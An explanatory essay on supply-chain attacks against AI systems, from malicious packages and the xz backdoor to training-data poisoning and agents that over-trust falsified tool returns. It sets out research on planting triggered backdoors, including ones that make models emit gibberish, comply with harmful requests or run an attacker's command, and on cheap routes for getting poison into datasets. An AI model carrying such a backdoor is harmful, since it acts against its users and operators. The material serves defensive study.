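# Why AI systems trust their training data, tools and components, and how attackers use that trust

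## What does an AI system take on trust, and how does ordinary software handle the same problem?

An AI supply chain is everything that goes into an AI system from outside: the data a model learned from, the file that holds the finished model, the software that runs it, and the tools and instructions that people attach to it later. Almost nobody makes all of these parts, and most developers download them, often for free and often from strangers. A part that someone else made is a component, and a supply-chain attack reaches its victim through a component the victim chose to use. The attacker can tamper with something upstream, meaning earlier in the chain of production, and wait for the victim to download it, without breaking into anything the victim owns.

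Such attacks are older than modern AI, and software engineers have spent decades developing defences against them. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) argue in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* that the main defences do not transfer to AI. Testing that claim requires examining what an AI system accepts, who or what accepts it, and how well the defences work on ordinary software.

To trust a component here means to use it without checking it, whether or not that is wise. People are mostly right, for example, to board planes without inspecting the engines.

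### A coding agent made of other people's parts

Suppose a small software firm wants a coding agent, a program that can read a bug report, search the firm's code and write a fix.

The firm first needs a model, which gets its abilities from training. A training program shows the model a stretch of text, has it predict what comes next, measures how far off the prediction was, and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make similar predictions slightly better. After an enormous number of these adjustments, the model can write code, and its makers save the weights to a file called a checkpoint. Training from scratch takes so many resources that only a few organisations do it, so the firm, like everyone else, downloads a checkpoint that one of them has released. The firm can judge the checkpoint by the name on the download page, the maker's description and some test scores, but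 it has not seen the training data, and the file itself is billions of numbers.

The firm then fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on a smaller, more specialised dataset. It finds a public collection of 50,000 bug reports and fixes, written by people it has never dealt with. An engineer reads thirty of them, is satisfied, and starts the run. For each of the 50,000 examples, the training program measures how badly the model predicts it and adjusts the weights to predict it better, whether or not the example was written in good faith.

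All of this runs on packages, which are bundles of ready-made code. The engineer types the names of a dozen, and the installer fetches them along with every package they depend on, directly or indirectly. All of that code runs with whatever access the engineer's machine allows.

A model on its own can only produce text. To do more than that, it has to run in a loop, and a model running this way is called an agent. A surrounding program fills the model's context window, which is all the text the model receives as input for its next output. The model outputs either an answer or a request to use a tool, for example to open a file. The program carries out the request, adds the result (the tool return) to the context window, and runs the model again. The loop continues until the model gives a final answer or the program stops it.

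For tools, the firm connects its agent to a server that someone else wrote for searching issue trackers. The server uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for linking agents to outside tools. When the agent connects, the server supplies tool descriptions, which are short texts on what each tool does and how to use it, and the agent program copies them into the context window. Last, the firm adds a skill, which is a package of written instructions, sometimes with code, that gives an agent a new ability. This skill contains instructions for upgrading old databases, and its text also goes into the context window.

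When the model starts on a bug report, its context window already holds text from the firm, the MCP server's author, the skill's author and whoever filed the bug. Agent programs usually label the source of each piece. But the model receives the labels and the contents as one sequence of text, and how much weight it gives a label depends on its training.

### Who or what does the trusting

"The AI trusted it" can describe several quite different events. A person may have decided to install something, a piece of software may have loaded it, or a model may have read it, either during training or in its context window. In the firm's case the acceptances fall out like this:

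| Component | The person who installs | The software that loads | The model that reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Goes by the maker's name and test scores | Turns the file into a running model | Plays no part: the file becomes the model |
| Fine-tuning dataset | Reads thirty examples of 50,000 | Feeds every example into training | Learns from every example |
| Packages | Types a dozen names | Fetches everything else they need and runs it | Plays no part |
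| MCP server | Enters an address | Copies tool descriptions and tool returns into the context window | Acts on both |
| Skill | Copies a folder | Adds the text to the context window and may run the code | Follows the instructions |

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. If harmful code runs when a program loads a package, the model isn't involved and the firm has an ordinary malware problem. This happened in early 2026 with LiteLLM, a package that many AI systems depend on, when attackers published a release that stole credentials. In data poisoning, an attacker instead adds misleading examples to the fine-tuning dataset to change what the model learns. A virus scanner has nothing to find in that case, because the packages are clean, the loader works normally, and no harmful code runs.

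### The argument

The case that AI systems are unusually exposed to bad components comes down to four premises.

1. **The system has no built-in check on its inputs.** Training programs, loaders and models use what arrives, without first establishing that it is genuine or that its maker meant well.
2. **A tampered input can look normal.** It need not crash anything, score badly on tests or read strangely.
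3. **People cannot make up for the missing check by inspection.** Examining the component does not reliably reveal what it will do.
4. **People cannot make up for it by proof of origin.** No dependable record shows who made the component, from what, and by which process.

If all four hold, a tampered component that looks normal simply gets used.

Premises 3 and 4 must both be true, because good provenance (the record of who made a component, from what and how) can substitute for inspection, and vice versa. For example, a pharmacist cannot tell by looking whether a pill contains the right drug, but that hardly matters if the batch number leads back to a factory the pharmacist has reason to trust.

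Premises 1 and 2 apply to ordinary software about as well as they do to AI. A package installer does not assess anyone's intentions, and a malicious line of code can look as ordinary as the lines around it. If AI is worse off, the difference has to come mostly from inspection and provenance.

AI systems arguably do differ from ordinary software in how well people can inspect their components. Cesarano and Monperrus divide AI components into symbolic ones, such as scripts and prompt templates, whose behaviour a person can work out from their contents, and trained ones, such as checkpoints, whose behaviour nobody can work out that way. *Same same but also different* (Chuvakin, 2025), Google's guidance on AI supply chains, calls manual review of a model impossible. But this difficulty applies to only some of what the firm acquires. The skill is a page or two of plain English and the packages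 are code, so people can read both. Anyone with enough patience could also read all 50,000 training examples, although they still wouldn't know what a model would learn from them together.

Some practitioners doubt that AI needs separate treatment. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (Hamer, Morrison and colleagues, 2026) reports on a closed meeting of 12 people from six US government agencies, held under a rule against identifying speakers. Participants said that systems built on language models are still software, and that analysing them purely as AI misses most of the problem. They also worried that public models could be compromised despite millions of downloads, and wanted to know what had gone into them.

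### How much of it nobody chose

Cesarano and Monperrus tried to measure how much software an AI system depends on. They listed the tasks such a system requires, from collecting data to serving answers, and asked a language model to suggest open-source projects for each. They kept only projects whose use in production they could confirm from a primary source, such as an AI lab's engineering blog. That left 48 projects, which declare 4,664 direct dependencies. Following each dependency to its own dependencies brought the total to 11,508 packages.

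The 48 chosen projects contain 82.6 million lines of code, and the inherited packages add another 309 million, or nearly four lines for each line in the chosen projects. A person reading one line per second without sleeping would need more than twelve years to read all of the approximately 392 million lines.

The count of 392 million lines is too high for some firms, because the stack covers every stage of building and running an AI system, and a firm that downloads a finished checkpoint would use only some of it. The count is also incomplete, since Cesarano and Monperrus call the stack representative rather than exhaustive. They did not trace inherited packages for projects in C and C++, and their dependency graph leaves out things a system loads only while running, such as the drivers for its graphics chips. None of the lines is a model weight or a training example, so the figure covers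 only the part of an AI system that most resembles ordinary software, which is also the part with the best defences.

### How ordinary software earns trust

The oldest defence is that people can read a program's source code. Programmers write the source code, and a program called a compiler translates it into a binary, the form that a machine runs. Open-source projects publish their source code. Hamer and colleagues' participants pointed out that buyers of commercial software know who the vendor is but cannot see inside the product, while users of open-source software can see the code and its whole development history but may know the people behind it only by their usernames.

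Reading the source helps only if the file on your machine is the one that came from it. A hash, a short string of characters that a standard calculation produces from a file, helps check this. Changing even one byte produces a completely different hash, and with a sound method such as SHA-256, nobody knows how to make two files with the same hash. If the firm's download matches the hash that the maker published, the file has integrity, meaning that nobody has altered it since release. This check detects corruption and swapped files, but it doesn't protect against an attacker who can also change the published hash, and it doesn't show whether the original was any good.

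Signatures protect against an attacker who controls the download page. The maker computes a signature from the file using a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. A valid signature means that someone with the secret key approved exactly this file, but that person could be an attacker.

Packages also change after developers start using them. An installer may fetch the newest version by default, so developers pin versions by listing the exact release of each package they use, including the inherited ones. SLSA's *Threats & mitigations*, part of an industry standard on supply chains, recommends pinning by hash rather than by version number, since the file behind a version number can change. According to *reproducible builds in language package managers* (2026), the programming language Go keeps a public log of package hashes, which exposes an author who alters a version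 after publishing it. Pinning prevents unexpected changes, but it also delays security fixes and doesn't help if the pinned version was already bad. Some teams now wait from a day to several weeks before taking any new release, so that others can find problems first.

None of these checks covers the step where source code is compiled into a binary. An attacker who breaks into the build machine can add code during that step, and the resulting binary will still have a correct hash and a genuine signature. Reproducible builds are the strongest defense against this. Reproducible Builds' *Definitions* calls a build reproducible if anyone with the same source, build environment and instructions can recreate the output bit for bit. Independent parties can then compile the source themselves and compare hashes, and a mismatch means that something differed between the builds.

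In one attack of this sort, somebody repackaged Xcode, Apple's toolkit for app developers, with malicious code inside and put the installers on a Chinese file-sharing service. Developers who used them unknowingly shipped infected apps. Reproducible Builds points out that recompiling those apps with a clean compiler would have made the problem easy to see.

Getting builds to match is difficult because file order, timestamps and language settings can all change the output, and a single difference makes the comparison fail. The Go team had to remove ten sources of variation from its own toolchain. Since then an outside engineer, Andrew Ayer, has checked more than 2,672 builds of it, and every one matched. Debian, one of the main Linux distributions, went further in May 2026 by requiring its packages to be reproducible. Gevers (2026) announced the requirement in *bits from the release team* and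 said that Debian's software now stops new packages that fail the test from moving towards the next stable version. Gevers added soon afterwards that there would be exceptions. Debian may not need many, since Linuxiac's *Debian Now Blocks Non-Reproducible Packages from Testing* put the share of successfully reproduced packages at over 98%.

When nobody is going to rebuild the software, an attestation, which is a signed statement about how a component was made, can help. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades such statements, and its Build track has three levels above zero. At Level 1, a package comes with a record of how it was built, which catches honest mistakes but is trivial to forge. Level 2 requires a hosted build service to write and sign the record, so that tampering after the build can be detected. Level 3 requires the service to isolate builds from one another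 and keep its signing keys out of their reach, which protects against tampering during the build. At every level, the recipient has to compare the record with what they expected, because a genuine record can name the wrong source repository, and only a user who knows the right one can catch this.

A related system, in-toto, covers the whole pipeline, not just the build. Each step produces a signed record of its inputs and outputs, so a checker can spot a missing step or a file that changed between steps. The government participants valued in-toto but said it isn't usable. One reported that some companies were making projects open source just to avoid writing attestations. A 2025 US executive order required software suppliers to provide machine-readable attestations, but a later order rolled back that requirement. Participants also compared the limits of process records to a clean kitchen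 that can still produce dangerous food, since a well-documented process doesn't guarantee a safe product.

### Thompson's compiler

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, gave the classic demonstration that reading the source code is not enough in his lecture for the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. He described what he called the cutest program he ever wrote. He gave the lecture in 1983, according to *Reflections on Thompsons Reflections* (Coffee, 2004), and the text was published in August 1984.

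*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) describes an attack that relies on the C compiler being written in C, which means people need an existing compiler to make a new one. Thompson changed the compiler to recognise the source of the Unix login program and compile it so that it accepted both the real password and one he knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have seen this change, so he added a second one that made the compiler reinsert both changes whenever it compiled a copy of itself. He built that version once, installed it, and restored the original source. Each new compiler then inherited the sabotage from the one before it, and the login program stayed open to him "with no trace in source anywhere."

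Thompson concluded that you cannot trust code you did not totally create yourself, and that checking source code will not protect you from untrusted tools. His example was a sabotaged compiler, but an assembler or a chip's microcode would also have worked, and sabotage is harder to find at lower levels.

Programmers can now check a suspect compiler for this kind of sabotage. They compile its source with a second, unrelated compiler, use the result to compile the same source again, and check whether the output is identical to the suspect compiler. They still have to trust that the second compiler doesn't contain the same sabotage, and the check works only because a careful build gives the same output every time. *S3C2 Summit 2025-03* (2025) reports that participants at an industry meeting in March 2025 still brought up Thompson's lecture while discussing how hard it is to find any anchor point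 for trust.

### The code that nobody read

Thompson's attack was a clever demonstration. The more ordinary weakness of open source is that people can read the code but don't. A government participant told Hamer and colleagues that no one is really looking at it.

Imtiaz and Williams (2022), in *Are your dependencies code reviewed?*, took the 1,000 most downloaded packages in each of four public registries and searched GitHub for evidence that someone other than the author had reviewed each change in each package's latest ten updates. Only 9.0% of the packages had a full review for every update in the sample, and 20.1% of updates included at least one file that was missing from the project's public source repository. Most of the explanations for such files are mundane, for example that a program generates them at release time. The search would have missed reviews that happened outside GitHub,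 so 9.0% may be somewhat too low. But less popular packages are unlikely to have higher review rates.

An attack discovered in 2024 exploited this trust. Its target was xz, a file-compression tool that nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages use, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026). Lasse Collin maintained it alone and without pay. The engineer Russ Cox reconstructed the attack in *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024). In October 2021, somebody using the name Jia Tan began sending in small, useful improvements. In spring 2022, other accounts, which Cox thinks were probably fake, started complaining that Collin was too slow and should hand over to someone new. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health issues and that this was an unpaid hobby project, but he gave Tan more and more responsibility. By the end of 2022 Tan could change the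 code directly, and by March 2023 Tan was publishing releases.

Przymus and Durieux (2025), in *Wolves in the Repository*, found that Tan then did most of the project's maintenance in 2023, including translations and the build system. In February 2024 Tan published a version with a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular input is present. On affected machines, it let someone with the right secret key run commands through the remote login service without logging in. Most of the malicious material was among test files that reviewers had no reason to open. The piece that activated it was in the release package but not in the public repository.

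Checking hashes would not have exposed the backdoor, because the files were the ones Tan had released. The signatures were also valid, since Tan made and signed both bad releases, as Larhzu (Collin's username) confirms in *xz backdoor* (2024). Reproducible builds would not have helped anyone who started from the release package, because everyone would have reproduced the same backdoor. Waiting a few weeks before updating would not quite have been enough, because nearly five weeks passed between the first bad release and its exposure.

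Comparing the package with the repository would have revealed the extra piece, but Przymus and Durieux note that the two normally differ, and Imtiaz and Williams's figure of one update in five suggests that such a comparison would raise many false alarms. A rule that releases must be built directly from the repository by a hosted build service, as in SLSA's higher levels, would probably have stopped this particular release. It would not have dealt with Tan, who was an authorised insider. The first full version of SLSA did not cover changes that such insiders make to the source, and only version 1.2 added a set of levels for source code.

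Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, found the backdoor after noticing that remote logins on a test version of Debian were using too much processor time. He measured a login attempt at about 0.8 seconds, when it should have taken 0.3 (Freund, 2024, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*). He first assumed that the problem was in Debian's own package. By the time he found the backdoor, the bad versions had reached test and pre-release editions of several Linux distributions but had not spread widely. Przymus and Durieux credit the discovery partly to luck, which seems right.

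From that point on, though, being able to read the code helped a great deal. Freund, who stressed that he was not a security researcher, traced the delay to the hidden code and published an account of it, and Debian immediately went back to an older version. Two months later, Collin had finished reviewing the project's history and released a clean version. He left the remaining malicious files in the repository because he could establish that they were harmless without the missing piece.

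## Why does training accept the data it is given?

Lasse Collin, who maintained xz, could have rejected any of Jia Tan's contributions, but a training run has no one in that role. Once a document is in the dataset, the training program adjusts the model's weights to predict it, whoever wrote it, because training tries to minimize the model's prediction error on the dataset.

### An average with no column for the author

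Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token in a training document, the prediction error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave that token. The error is about 0.7 if that probability was 50%, and about 4.6 if it was 1%.

Averaging these errors over a document gives the document's loss, written ℓ(θ; xᵢ), where xᵢ is the document and θ stands for all the model's weights. Training searches for weights that make the average loss over all n documents as small as possible:

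L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ)

The formula gives every document the same weight, 1/n, and has no term for who wrote it, whether it is true, or why somebody put it online. A page from a medical textbook and a page by someone selling a fake cure count equally. If the model predicts the fake-cure page badly, the program changes the model's weights to predict it better. It usually changes them more than it would for a page the model already predicts well, because bigger errors produce bigger corrections.

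Developers can favour some sources over others, for example by removing pages that look like spam or by including good sources more than once. But they make those choices before training starts, and training gives full weight to any data they don't remove.

A textbook example shows how one bad value affects an average. Ten sensors measure the same thing. Nine of them read 10 and one reads 1,000. The single number with the smallest average squared error is always the mean, which here is 109. That is far from every reading, but its average squared error is 88,209, compared with 98,010 for the more sensible answer of 10. The median, the middle value when the readings are in order, is 10, and it would still be 10 if four of the ten sensors read 1,000.

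Statisticians know how to limit the damage from bad data, so why does nobody train language models on something more like a median?

### Rare text is often good text

When several sensors measure the same quantity, a reading far from the others is probably wrong. This check doesn't work for training documents, because they aren't measurements of a single true value. The closest equivalent to an outlier is a document that the model predicts badly, and many of those are genuine, such as a grammar of a language with few speakers, a proof in a narrow branch of mathematics, or a case report on a rare disease. A developer who removed every surprising document would lose much of what makes the model useful.

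*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) analyzes this trade-off in a mathematical model where rare, extreme examples carry real information. The learner in the model caps the influence of any one example. Lowering the cap reduces the influence of poisoned examples but also discards some of the information in the rare ones. The best cap depends on how much poisoned data there is, and it still leaves some damage.

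A cap also does little against poison that isn't extreme. An attacker can write fluent text on an ordinary subject, which a spam filter or an engineer is unlikely to reject. Adding clean data doesn't reliably solve the problem either. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that poisoned examples with little or no effect alone can implant a backdoor once they are mixed with clean examples of the same kind.

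### The 250-document study

For years, the size of training datasets looked like a defence against poisoning. Researchers who studied poisoning in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from web text, generally assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the data. One earlier group used 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so on that assumption the attacker has to supply more poisoned text for a larger model, and the amount soon becomes impractical.

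In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025). They trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion weights. Each model got about 20 tokens of text per weight, a standard recipe for making good use of computing power. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text at random positions. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They ran each combination of model size, dataset size and number of poisoned documents three times, which produced 72 models.

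The poison was meant to implant a backdoor that would make the model write gibberish after a particular phrase, the trigger, and write normally otherwise. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. They gave each model 300 passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of its output. Text was already visibly damaged when perplexity rose by 50.

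The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, increasing perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, and the table compares that amount with the standard dataset for each model. The last column gives the number of documents of the same length that an attacker would need to fill 0.1% of the dataset.

| Model size (weights) | Training text (tokens) | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a 0.1% share |
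|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

The poison's share of the data falls by a factor of more than 20 from the top row to the bottom, but the attack works about equally well. Models of different sizes also learned the backdoor after training on roughly the same number of poisoned documents, regardless of how much clean text came in between.

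With the sensors, 99,999 good readings would drown out a single bad one. Clean documents probably don't drown out the poison in the same way because a language model learns what to predict in each context, rather than one answer for everything. The clean documents don't contain the trigger, so they provide no evidence about what should follow it, and a change to the weights that matters only after the trigger barely worsens the model's predictions on clean text. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned text to learn the poisoned behavior, but they leave that for others to investigate.

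They found the same pattern with a different behaviour, switching from English to German. They continued training a half-trained public model of 6.9 billion weights on data containing between 0.1% and 5% poisoned examples. The attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had trained on.

The fine-tuning result matters more for a company like the small firm with its 50,000 bug reports. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight chat model on data that taught it to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The attack's success again depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. Having 50,000 examples rather than 5,000 therefore gives the firm little protection if the same few hundred are bad. Its tests might not reveal the attack either, since the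 poisoned models still refused harmful requests without the trigger and did about as well on standard benchmarks.

### How far the result carries

Producing gibberish is harmless and probably easy to teach. A model with 13 billion weights is also small compared with the leading models. Anthropic says in its own account of the study that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviour, such as writing insecure code. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) similarly argues that the result makes poisoning more plausible but does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data.

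After pretraining, developers put a model through post-training, further rounds of training that turn a text predictor into a helpful assistant or agent, and this might remove the backdoor. Souly and colleagues didn't test realistic post-training, but they found that the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened when training continued on clean text alone. The speed varied with how they had mixed in the poisoned data.

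Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied both questions in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned the pretraining text of three models, the largest with 4 billion weights, then used only clean post-training data to turn each into an agent that operates a computer by typing commands. They designed the backdoor to make the agent run a command chosen by the attacker.

The backdoor survived in models of all three sizes. With 0.1% of the pretraining text poisoned, the largest model ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts containing the trigger, compared with 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. A different kind of trigger had much lower success rates, reaching 10.5% for the largest model, but they also rose with model size. Without a trigger, the poisoned models almost never ran the command, and they scored about the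 same as clean models on ordinary tests.

That result is bad news about post-training, but it doesn't confirm that 250 documents are enough. A share of 0.1% meant around half a million documents here. Hu and colleagues also tried much smaller doses, with the weaker kind of trigger and one run per dose. At 2,500 documents, ten times as many as in the gibberish study, the attack worked on 1.4% of prompts, against 20.0% for the full dose in a comparable run. An intermediate dose did slightly worse than the smallest one, so the attack barely worked at these doses and the differences between them are mostly noise. On this evidence, making a model take a harmful action requires far more poisoned documents than making it produce gibberish. Because all three models trained on the same amount of text, we can't tell from this experiment whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the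 data mattered.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) suggests the opposite about model size. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues poisoned models with text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, without a trigger, then tested which company the models preferred in matched sentences. In a model with 1.3 billion weights, a 0.1% dose of this text raised the preference for the favoured company from 52.5% to 71.5%, but only 2.6 points of that 19-point increase remained after clean post-training. The smallest model, with 65 million weights, kept about 40% of its increase.

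So larger models held on to more of the poison in one experiment and less in the other. The two groups used different post-training and planted very different things, and I would put most weight on the second difference if the choice were forced by the data; 

a general liking for Boeing competes with everything the model later learns about answering questions, whereas clean post-training data may never touch a rule that applies only after a trigger.

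Broad changes do seem to depend on the poison's share of the data. Halder and colleagues write the loss of a partly poisoned dataset as a weighted sum, where ε is the poisoned share:

L(θ) = (1 − ε) L_clean(θ) + ε L_poison(θ)

Halder and colleagues then measured how much worse their models became at predicting clean text. The damage grew roughly as a power of ε, so a small share did little harm. In a smooth textbook case, doubling a small ε would quadruple the damage. The real models didn't follow that rule exactly, and the researchers think rare, informative examples may be the reason.

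*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports something similar for fine-tuning. Training a model on bad answers in one narrow area can make it misbehave in unrelated areas, but with a dataset of 6,000 examples, this happened only when the share of bad data passed a threshold somewhere between 25% and 75%. The dataset size never changed, so this experiment also can't show whether the number of bad examples matters or their share. Still, an attacker appears to need a lot of data to ruin a model's general behaviour, but may need very little to plant a narrow, hidden response.

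### Getting the documents into the dataset

These researchers all put the poison into the dataset themselves. A real attacker has to get it into the dataset first, and Anthropic argues that this has always been the harder part. Someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could add more poison by making the page longer.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that some datasets are easy to poison. Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and everyone who wants the data downloads the images from those addresses. But domain names expire, and whoever buys an expired one controls what its addresses deliver. Someone who trains on the dataset two years later may therefore get something other than the harmless picture its compiler saw.

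Carlini and colleagues checked ten such datasets and found that $1,000 would have bought enough expired domains to control at least 0.02% of the images in each. For two of them, LAION-400M and COYO-700M, $60 would have been enough to control 0.01%, or tens of thousands of images. Older datasets were easier targets because more of their domains had expired. They also described an attack on datasets built from periodic copies of Wikipedia. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but the copying follows a predictable schedule, so an attacker can make a bad edit just before a copy is made, and the edit stays in the dataset after editors remove it from the site.

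The fix for the image datasets was to check hashes, which also protect software downloads. If the list includes a hash of each image, the downloader can reject any image that has changed. Six of the ten datasets adopted this. The check also rejects harmless changes, such as when a website resizes a picture, and it protects only against images swapped after the hashes were recorded. At the time, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale dataset.

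Text datasets usually contain the text itself, so an attacker has to get past the developers' filters. Graf and colleagues estimated how often text planted in public comment sections would end up in a dataset. They sampled 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use, and simulated the comments on saved copies to avoid spamming real sites. About 3.4% of the pages had comments. The planted text survived conversion from web page to plain text in 71.9% of those cases, and 5.5% of the surviving text passed the filters of one openly documented dataset. At those rates, planted text would get into the dataset from about 0.13% of the sampled pages.

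The filters removed almost 95% of the planted text, but pages with ordinary comments survived only slightly more often, at 7.2%. This suggests that the filters were mostly removing low-quality pages and had no particular ability to spot poison. At a success rate of 0.13%, getting 250 documents through would take roughly 190,000 attempts, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automation. Websites may block many of these attempts, and other developers' filters may be stricter. Text in automated adverts never reached the dataset because the crawler didn't capture it.

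Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, this rewriting removed gibberish and other strange-looking poison, but about two-thirds of the plausible false claims planted in the text kept their meaning.

### Have propaganda sites already done this?

Networks of pro-Russian websites publish articles in bulk, and chatbots have sometimes repeated their claims. One explanation is that the articles entered the training data and changed the models. A rival explanation is that chatbots repeat such claims when little else has been written on the subject. Many chatbots search the web before they answer, and a search for an obscure rumour may turn up only the sites that invented it. The false claim is then in the context window and may not be in the weights at all.

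Asking a chatbot the same question again with search turned off helps show which explanation is right, which its original answer alone can't do. If the model still repeats the claim, it probably learned it in training. Scarcity could still be the underlying cause, because if nearly every document on a subject contains the same false claim, a model that predicts those documents well will produce it too.

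Graf and colleagues show that the training route is possible, but they planted their own text and did not study real propaganda sites. Post-training also removed most of the planted preference in the larger models, which gives some reason for doubt. For obscure claims, scarcity seems the simpler explanation. It would also call for a different remedy, because filtering the training data doesn't change what a chatbot finds when it searches.

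### Can a model learn whom to believe?

A model may be able to discount bad sources even though the formula has no term for the source. The document xᵢ may contain clues about where it came from, and if those clues help the model predict other text, training can teach the model to use them.

*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) demonstrated this with an artificial dataset. The researchers gave famous people meaningless aliases and fine-tuned a model on questions and answers about them. The dataset also contained definitions saying which alias belonged to whom. Each definition began with one of two random strings, which served as labels for two sources. Definitions with the first label always agreed with the answers, and definitions with the second label never did.

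The second round of training used new aliases and gave only their definitions, with nothing to show which were true. Even so, the model afterwards answered questions better about people whose definitions carried the reliable label. It had learned more from the source with the better record, without being instructed to. The effect was small, became noticeable at around one billion weights, and grew with model size.

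This habit can also mislead the model. When the reliable label was right most of the time but not always, the model took up that label's false definitions more than the other label's true ones. Jia Tan exploited the same weakness in people by doing two years of good work first. In one test, the model learned better from a brand-new label than from the reliable one, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues couldn't explain why. They caution that they used only toy data and have no settled explanation of the mechanism.

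Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, looked for the effect in more realistic text. They fine-tuned a 70-billion-weight model on 40,000 invented documents that supported a false claim, such as that bakers should bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The model adopted the claim about as firmly whether the documents cited well-known institutions, made-up ones or none. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the model's belief slightly on some tests, but that edit changed more than how authoritative the text seemed. Consistency between the documents and direct repetition of the claim mattered much more.

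The two findings can both be true, because Krasheninnikov and colleagues' labels predicted the truth perfectly, while an institution's name in ordinary web text is a much weaker clue. Slocum and colleagues also used so many documents to support each claim that repetition may have outweighed everything else.

The model's existing knowledge did protect it to some extent. Claims that contradicted basic facts took hold less firmly. A model trained on the false claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but could still identify it as an error when asked to criticise a text that stated it. False claims also typically needed between 2,000 and 10,000 documents to take hold, many more than the 250 that were enough to produce gibberish, although the two experiments differ in too many ways for a close comparison. This fits the explanation for why backdoors need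 so few documents, since the model has already been trained on a lot of text about gravity but none about the trigger.

Most pretraining gives a model little chance to learn about sources. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a test of media literacy in language models, points out that pretraining documents arrive without information about where they came from. A model therefore has to tell sources apart mainly by superficial style, which is easy to imitate. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that models favour more credible sources when the context window names them, but this happens after training.

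An obvious improvement is to put the source into the training text. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) did this by placing each document's web address in front of it for the first 90% of training. A model with 1.6 billion weights trained this way matched an ordinary one while using 33% less data. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) compared web addresses with quality scores and topic labels, and also found that addresses speed up learning.

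The aim in both cases was efficiency, and the benefit may have little to do with trust. In the metadata experiments, scrambled addresses that the model couldn't read also helped, which suggests that the addresses mainly indicated which documents belonged together. This grouping might still be a useful starting point, since a model has to link documents from the same source before it can learn that the source is unreliable.

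A web address is weak evidence of who wrote the content, though. A stranger can buy an expired domain and publish at its old addresses, and a comment left under a newspaper article carries the newspaper's address.

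## Do models check what their tools tell them?

After training, an agent keeps taking in text that other people control. Suppose the small firm's coding agent queries the issue tracker and gets back false information, such as the wrong version number for a fix. The result contains no hidden instructions (text that tries to give the agent orders), which are a separate problem. The model may know from training that the information is wrong. Will it say so, or repeat what the tool returned?

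Researchers study this by deliberately falsifying tool returns and reading the final answers. The adoption rate is how often the false content a tool returns reaches the final answer. A high adoption rate doesn't prove that a model trusts its tools too much, because a model asked for yesterday's exchange rate, for example, can rely only on the search result. The override rate is a fairer measure of excessive trust. It measures how often false content replaces a correct answer, counting only questions that the same model answers correctly without the tool.

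### Fourteen models and three falsified tools

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, measured both rates for 14 models. They used three tools: web search, a code executor that runs short programs, and a sub-agent, which is a second model that does part of the task and returns the result. For each tool, they changed only the part of a genuine output that affected the answer.

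To test search, researchers asked agents 418 factual questions and had another model rewrite the search results so that a false answer fitted the surrounding text. They used three kinds of false answer. The most plausible were real values that had once been correct or were easy to confuse with the right one. For example, an agent asked who the German chancellor was would read that it was Olaf Scholz, who no longer held the office. The second kind came from a different question, so the chancellor was given as "11". The third kind was made up, such as an invented name for the chancellor.

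The sub-agent returned five-sentence summaries of research papers and novels. The researchers either replaced a main claim with a false one or added a false claim to the true ones. The code executor worked on 300 arithmetic problems. The researchers multiplied or divided every number it printed by a factor of at most 2 in the milder version and between about 2 and 101 in the harsher one. For half the problems they also reversed the sign.

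| Tool | Correct without the tool | Adoption, most plausible version | Override, most plausible version | Adoption, other versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% | 12.6% (unrelated answer), 36.9% (invented answer) |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% | 27.3% (added claim) |
| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% | 24.5% (larger error) |

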